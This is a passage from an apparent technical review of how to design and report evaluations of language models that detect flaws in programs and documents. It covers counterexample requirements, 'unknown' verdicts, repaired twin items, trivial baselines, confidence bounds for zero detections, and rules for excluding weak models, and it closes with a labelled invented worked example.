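Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules and sorted them into 32 groups of related rules. They had Claude Opus 5 examine each group five times under two sets of instructions. One set asked only for inconsistencies. The other required a concrete situation, an argument that no response could satisfy both rules, and an argument that the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict. Two people reviewed every reported inconsistency.

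| Instructions | Candidates reported | Confirmed by reviewers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report inconsistencies | 221 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Report them with a witness and supporting arguments | 13 | 5 | 38.5% |

The reviewers had to read about 74 candidates for each real inconsistency under the plain instructions, and fewer than three under the stricter ones. Most invalid reports resulted from overlooking something in the document, such as an explicit exception or a worked example. The stricter instructions did not reduce the number of confirmed findings, though a difference of two is too small to show that they increased it. The experiment introduced the witness and the arguments at the same time, so it can't show which helped more.

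Under the stricter instructions, 160 requests produced only 17 reports before Xie and colleagues merged duplicates, so at least 143 requests produced none. Those 143 answers are close to uniform, but nobody knows how many inconsistencies the document contains, so recall and the number of correct "no" answers are both unknown.

### What an "unknown" verdict adds

A model's failure to produce a counterexample does not prove that the program is correct, so a test needs a separate verdict for that case. SV-COMP, for example, uses UNKNOWN, which scores zero.

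*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) compared four language models with three conventional verifiers on C programs from SV-COMP. Each model summarised in plain English what every function required and did, starting at the bottom of the call chain, and used each summary to check the functions that called the one it described. The models gave a definite answer on all 2,786 tasks, while the conventional tools often returned "unknown".

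Li and Song define a positive as a program that satisfies the property, but in their scoring and discussion they use the term for a violation. The figures below use the definition from their scoring. The points are simple sums under SV-COMP's scheme, without its category weighting or any requirement that the models supply witnesses.

| Verifier | Recall | Wrong verdicts | "Unknown" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
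| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 358 | 0 | −2,198 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 415 | 0 | −4,439 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 395 | 0 | −5,279 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.6% | 530 | 0 | −6,824 |
| CPAchecker | 92.7% | 0 | 247 | 3,904 |
| Symbiotic | 96.4% | 2 | 301 | 3,682 |
| UAutomizer | 49.0% | 0 | 895 | 3,162 |

UAutomizer has the lowest recall in the table, but it never labeled a flawed program safe. It returned "unknown" for all 646 flawed programs that it did not catch. GPT-5.4 caught far more flawed programs but labeled 165 others safe. If the test had recorded "unknown" as "no flaw", UAutomizer would have seemed to make almost four times as many dangerous mistakes as GPT-5.4.

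Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show how a scoring rule can encourage uniform "no" answers. The model was right 99.7% of the time when it called a program safe, but only 78% of the time when it reported a flaw, below the roughly 94% needed to break even under SV-COMP's scoring. If Sonnet had always answered "unknown" instead of reporting a flaw, its score would have risen from −2,198 to 2,204, but its recall would have dropped from 99.7% to zero.

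A witness requirement is a better solution. Sonnet would have scored 3,466 points with no loss of recall if it had supplied a valid witness for every real flaw and a checker had rejected its 354 false alarms. Li and Song did not test whether the model could write those witnesses, and the Dafny results suggest that it would fail on many.

Lahiri's procedure also lets a model abstain. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried first to refute each program and then to prove it correct, it reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right on 118 of those, or 92%. When asked the plain question, it was right on 148 and wrong on 58. The checked procedure produced 30 fewer correct answers and 48 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The 92% accuracy is still slightly below SV-COMP's break-even point.

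### False witnesses and faulty checkers

A checker confirms that a witness breaks the formal version of a claim, which may differ from what the programmer meant or from how the real system behaves. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system that finds counterexamples in separate pieces of code. For instance, a function might crash on a negative length that the rest of the program never passes to it. The system therefore checks whether callers can supply the failing input, runs the code on it, and does a final audit of whether the situation is realistic. The paper reports that for large real programs, this validation accounts for more of the difficulty than the search.

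Running the original program avoids some of these errors. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a model first judges whether each finding is a real bug. A test then calls the faulty function in a normal copy of the application. If the failure appears, another test tries to trigger it through a public entry point, such as one open to ordinary users. A bug counts as confirmed only if a test reproduces it.

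Strict validation can also reject real flaws. Lahiri's refutation procedure requires a proof that the program fails every time it runs on the chosen input. Some bugs also depend on the time or on another service's reply, so no input alone guarantees the failure. A model could describe such a bug correctly and still be unable to give the required proof. *Agentic Model Checking* has a similar limitation, because its test environment controls only part of the system and can miss bugs that appear on the real platform.

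If no mechanical checker exists, an evaluator might use another language model, but its judgments can be unreliable. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) reports that a model accepted at most 3% of corrupted counterexample packages but rejected between 70% and 100% of the valid ones. In the responses that the researchers inspected, the model rejected a sound counterexample because the original program still contained the bug, so it was judging the program instead of the evidence. A simple validator that compared the recorded inputs with the required range made neither error, although the corruptions in this test were easy to detect that way.

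A checker like this could by itself reduce measured recall to near zero. If a model supplied valid witnesses for 45 of 100 flaws and the checker rejected 70% of them, measured recall would be under 14%. If the checker rejected all of them, measured recall would be zero.

Requiring a witness may also lead a weak model to answer "none" more often. If the instructions allow only a valid input or "none", a model that detects a possible flaw but can't construct the input has no way to report it accurately. If the model that reports 45 flaws and writes valid witnesses for 9 learned to report only those 9, its recall would still be 9%, but the record would no longer include the 36 failed attempts, which are evidence that it had detected those flaws. Lahiri's results don't show models switching to "none" in this way, since Haiku's rejected runs were attempts that failed the checks. The nearest evidence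 is Madiraju's experiment, in which a small model recognised fewer contradictions once it also had to label each question.

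## How should the evaluation be designed and reported?

An answer of "none" reveals too little on its own to identify its cause, so the evaluator has to build the necessary comparisons into the test before running it. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Pair every flawed item with a repaired version of similar length.
2. Add easy and moderately hard flaws as positive controls.
3. Confirm that the flaw can be found from exactly what the model will see.
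4. Score a few rules that ignore the content, such as always answering "none".
5. Let the model answer "flaw", "no flaw" or "unknown", and require a counterexample with "flaw".
6. Count timeouts, cut-off answers and unreadable text separately.
7. Decide before the main run how weak a model must be to drop out of a comparison of methods.

### Repaired twins and graded controls

A repaired twin shares its subject, its style and most of its code with the flawed original, so if a model consistently judges the two differently, the repair is the likely reason. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 models such pairs of C and C++ functions. They compared the results with those of an imaginary model that flags each function at random with probability p. It flags both versions of a pair with probability p² and clears both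 with probability (1 − p)². It gets both right with probability p(1 − p) and both wrong with the same probability, so the number of pairs it gets fully right minus the number it gets fully wrong is zero on average for any p. For 37 of the 68 models, this difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Subtracting the share of pairs a model reverses from the share it judges correctly can change which model looks better. On the largest set of pairs, Qwen3-8B judged 20.7% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 17.7% correctly. But Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of pairs and Opus reversed 1.9%, so Opus leads by 15.8 points to 9.5 after the subtraction. When every function gets a verdict, this difference equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. A model that very rarely reports errors therefore still scores close to zero, so the evaluator also needs a forced-choice test.

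The two versions in each pair should also be similar in length. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the patched version was longer 87.5% of the time, so a model that always picked the shorter version as the flawed one would be right that often in a forced choice, without understanding any code.

Positive controls show whether the test can detect success. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before researchers collect their data, asks whether a plan includes positive controls and guards against floor and ceiling effects. In a test of flaw detection, an easy control might be a function called "max" that returns the smaller number. A moderate control might be a loop that stops one item too early, and a subtle one might be the Math.abs flaw. All controls should use the same prompt and scoring as the main items.

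Controls that every model passes confirm that the equipment works, but they are weak evidence of ability. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on repairing and rebuilding software, and used the cheap model Haiku 4.5 to gauge how hard their tasks were. It passed two of the 13 rebuilding tasks, and all seven other models also got full marks on those two. The researchers kept both tasks but did not treat success on them as evidence of capability.

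### Can anyone find the flaw from the prompt?

An answer key can be right about a flaw that the prompt doesn't reveal. Li and Hai (2026) clearly demonstrate this in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, although their tester is a set of calculations, not a language model, and it checks optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of decisions.

Suppose a bakery has 200 kilograms of flour and must bake at least 50 loaves. The tester sets the flour to zero. No plan can now deliver the loaves, so a correct model has no solution. If the model leaves out the flour limit, it will still produce a plan, which reveals the omission.

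The tester needs an independent statement of the problem's constraints to detect that the plan should be impossible. With that statement, it caught 42.9% of the 846 omissions, including all 270 for which the statement guaranteed detection. Without it, the tester had to derive its expectations from the faulty model, which contained no trace of the deleted constraint, and it caught none. It raised no false alarms on correct models in either case. On omissions, the tester without the statement gave the same results as a verifier that always answers "none", although only the available information had changed.

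Security tests often leave out necessary information in this way. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined functions from the most widely used vulnerability datasets. For more than 90% of them, deciding whether the function was vulnerable required seeing more of the program. One function divides by a number that its caller supplies, and crashes if that number is zero. The dataset leaves out the callers, so nobody can tell from it whether this can happen. Simple classifiers that saw only word counts scored about as well as the leading systems, so high scores don't prove that the necessary information was there.

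An evaluator can prove that a flaw is detectable by showing, using only the text of the prompt, that the known counterexample breaks the claim. This establishes that the prompt contains enough information, but not that anyone could find the counterexample within the limits of the test.

Liu and colleagues developed an "achievability probe" for a similar problem. They normally checked their grading programs by running a reference solution through them, which cannot reveal a target that only the reference can meet. In the probe, they solved every case by the method the instructions prescribed and recorded the resulting error. The first time they used it, they found four accuracy targets that the prescribed methods missed, and they deleted one case. The equivalent test for flaws is to give a competent reviewer the model's prompt, tools and time limit, without the answer key, and see which flaws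 the reviewer finds.

Agreement among models can also be a sign of a bad item. In the same project, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference because the reference used a scale factor that the instructions never defined. In another case, four models gave the same wrong number and the reference was right. If several models answer "none" to the same item for the same reason, the evaluator should recheck the item but shouldn't delete it on that evidence alone. Liu and colleagues eventually found 28 defects in their grading, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

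### Baselines that ignore the content

Yin and colleagues ran three trivial verifiers on VerifierBench's own tests. One accepted every solution, one rejected every solution, and one accepted only the reference solution. Each task had to include an invalid solution that the first misjudged, a valid solution that the second misjudged, and a valid alternative to the reference that the third misjudged.

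They also looked for cases within a task that gave the verifier identical information but had opposite labels, since no verifier could get both right. Finally, they altered the reference verifiers one check at a time and confirmed that each change altered the verdict on at least one test case. In all, they dropped 45 of their 267 original tasks because of defects in the source material. In 35 of the 45, a program had counted skipped tests as passes.

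The baselines for a test of flaw detection should include always answering "none", always answering "flawed", and any shortcut the items might allow, such as flagging the shorter program. The evaluator should publish the baselines' scores beside the models' scores. If a model does no better than one of these baselines, its score is not evidence that it understood the code.

### "Unknown" and broken answers

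If the model may answer "unknown", the results need a table with a row for each answer and separate columns for flawed and sound items. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this layout for unclear scans, because leaving those patients out could limit a study to clear-cut cases. For a cautious estimate, it counts an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, a review of 114 diagnostic studies, fewer than 20% explained how they had handled unclear results.

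Results tables should give responses without a verdict their own row. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens, 19.3% of its responses lacked a verdict; at 32,768 tokens, none did. No single limit suits every model, however, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reached the higher limit in 10% of its responses. The scoring program also missed 14.1% of Ministral-3-8B's verdicts because the model often put them in bold.

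Using another language model to read the verdicts is risky because this scoring method can produce uniform "no" answers by itself. Cichoń and Dmitruk used Grok 4.3 to interpret responses, and it classified all 86 empty ones as "not vulnerable".

Evaluators should distinguish failures of the model from failures of the testing infrastructure. If a model uses up its allowance, the evaluator should keep the item in the total, as VerifierBench does. If the connection fails, the evaluator should repeat the run and report how often this happened. Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of their 215 runs because of connection or quota errors and reported them separately.

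### What a count of zero allows

If a model catches none of 20 flaws, its true recall could still be well above zero. Suppose the true recall is r. The chance of missing all n flaws is (1 − r)ⁿ, if the flaws are independent. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from this that the treatment is harmless.

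| Flaws tested, none caught | True recall could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the observed rate p is zero, so the error bars wrongly imply that a recall of 0% is exact. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. If a model detects 0 of 20 errors, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for its recall is 0% to 16%.

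The 20 flaws must be independent, because 20 attempts at one program, or 20 flaws from the same file, provide less information than 20 unrelated programs. The bound applies only to what the model reported under that protocol. A model that distinguishes flawed programs from sound ones well (high d′) can still score zero if its criterion for reporting a flaw is very strict (high c).

### Separate results for each task and model

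Averages can hide changes that cancel out. When Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra reason harder in one agent program, its overall score rose by only 0.5 points. Its score on code tasks rose by 3.8 points, but its score on tasks that involved changing the state of a system fell by 5.4. Rankings also vary between tasks. Kimi K2.6 came third of 19 models at checking calls to software tools and seventeenth on the system-state tasks.

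Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse each sub-task separately, since results from different sub-tasks don't behave like one random sample. Separate analysis makes the estimates less precise. If a test has 100 flaws split evenly among five types, each type has only 20, and a model that detects none of them could still have a true recall of up to 14% for that type. Evaluators therefore need to choose the types in advance and collect enough items of each.

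The report should also give results for each model, because a floor effect in the weak models can hide a gain in a strong one. But ranking the models is often unjustified. Across six sets of paired functions, Cichoń and Dmitruk could clearly separate neighbouring models in the ranking in only 3 of 36 comparisons.

### Should weak models be left out?

A researcher testing a new method has a good reason to leave out models that catch almost no errors. If a model can't do the task with or without the method, including it reveals little about the method and pulls the average gain towards zero.

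The argument against exclusion is that "too weak" can become an excuse for dropping unwelcome results. A researcher could test ten models, see gains in three, and decide afterwards that the other seven were unsuitable. Such selective reporting is common in other fields. *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes a comparison of psychology studies with their registered plans, which found that 40% of the published reports left out at least one experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome measure. The missing outcomes were much more likely to be negative than the reported ones.

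When a company uses the model to review its code, a flaw that the model misses because of a bad prompt or an output limit still reaches customers and does the same damage as if the model had missed it for any other reason.

Both sides are right about different claims:

- "The method helps models that can already find some flaws" permits exclusion under a rule fixed in advance.
- "The method helps language models" requires the results of every model tested.
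- "This model is fit to review our code" permits no exclusions. Unreadable answers on flawed programs count as misses, and so does "unknown" unless a person follows it up.

A fixed rule might admit a model to the comparison if, under the plain prompt, it catches at least 15 of 20 easy flaws, flags at most 3 of the 20 repaired versions, and catches at least 3 of 30 pilot flaws as hard as those in the main test. A model with a true recall of 20% on such hard flaws would meet the pilot requirement about 96% of the time, and one with a recall of 1% would meet it about once in 300 tries.

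The pilot flaws must not appear in the main test. Otherwise the exclusion rule would tend to select models that happened to do well with the plain prompt, and the new method would look worse than it is. The evaluator should still publish the excluded models' results, since they show how capable a model must be before the method has a measurable effect.

### One weak model from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model finds more flaws when it traces every variable before answering. The test has 100 programs with subtle flaws and 100 repaired twins, plus 20 easy and 20 moderate pairs as controls. Reviewers who saw only the prompts found all the flaws. These are the invented results for the subtle pairs:

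| Answer | Plain, flawed | Plain, sound | Tracing, flawed | Tracing, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, valid counterexample | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flaw, counterexample fails | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No flaw | 90 | 93 | 85 | 88 |
| Unknown | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| No readable verdict | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Tracing may still help, even though measured recall is 1% under both protocols. If tracing had raised the true recall from 1% to 4%, the model would still have caught at most one of the 100 flaws about 9% of the time. So far, the evaluator can report only this: "Under each protocol, the model produced a valid counterexample for 1 of 100 subtle flaws (95% interval, 0.2% to 5.4%)."

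With the plain prompt, the model catches 18 of the 20 easy flaws and 6 of the 20 moderate ones, so the prompt and the scoring work. The evaluator may write, "The model caught most easy flaws, some moderate ones and almost no subtle ones." If it had caught only 2 easy flaws, the evaluator would write, "The model failed the easy controls, so its results cannot show whether tracing helps." In the pilot, the model caught none of the 30 flaws, so the fixed rule removes it from the comparison of recall.

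The false alarms show whether the model was guessing. With the plain prompt, the model claimed a flaw in 2 flawed programs and 1 sound one, so the evaluator can write, "The model claimed too few flaws for its verdicts to show whether it can tell flawed programs from sound ones." If it had claimed flaws in 60 programs of each kind, reluctance to claim flaws could not explain the low recall, and the evaluator could write, "The model claimed flaws equally often in flawed and sound programs, and almost none of its counterexamples worked."

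The evaluator now makes the model choose the flawed program from each subtle pair, with the flawed version first in half of them. The model chooses correctly in 62 pairs with the plain prompt and 74 with tracing. Tracing corrects 20 wrong choices and makes 8 correct ones wrong. If the protocols were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The evaluator may write, "Tracing improved the model's choices between flawed and repaired programs, although recall stayed at 1%." If the model had scored about 52 under both protocols, the evaluator could write only, "We found no evidence that the model can tell these programs apart."

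Hints help show which part of the task is hard for the model. When told that a flaw exists, the model produces valid counterexamples for 5 of the 100 flawed programs. When the evaluator also marks the faulty line, and a harmless line in each twin, the number rises to 41. The evaluator can then report that the model can often construct a counterexample once it is shown the faulty line, but rarely finds that line itself. If the model had produced 40 when told only that a flaw exists, the evaluator could have reported that the model was able to find these flaws but did not show it when asked the plain question.

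Finally, the model gets 20 attempts at each flawed program with the plain prompt, and a computer checks every counterexample. If all the flaws were equally hard, a 1% success rate per attempt would lead the model to find about 18 of the 100 flaws. The model finds 4, so the evaluator may write, "Neither 20 attempts nor any prompt that a user could give led this model to find more than 5 of the 100 flaws." If the model had found 18, the evaluator would instead write, "A single attempt greatly understated what the model can find."

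Other combinations of results point to other causes:

| Pattern of results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The prompt does not contain enough information to establish the flaw | Faulty test item |
| Many responses have no readable verdict | Output limit, format or scoring |
| The model misses easy flaws too, but catches them with a clearer prompt | Badly put question |
| The model claims flaws in flawed and sound programs alike, and its counterexamples fail | Guessing |
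| Few false alarms, good forced choices, and many valid counterexamples once told that a flaw exists | Strict criterion or a search that stopped early |
| Good forced choices, but valid counterexamples only when shown the line | Weak search |
| Repeated attempts find many different flaws | Too small a budget |
| Easy flaws caught, but forced choices near 50% on subtle ones, and hints, tools and retries all fail | Capability limit, as far as the trials can show |
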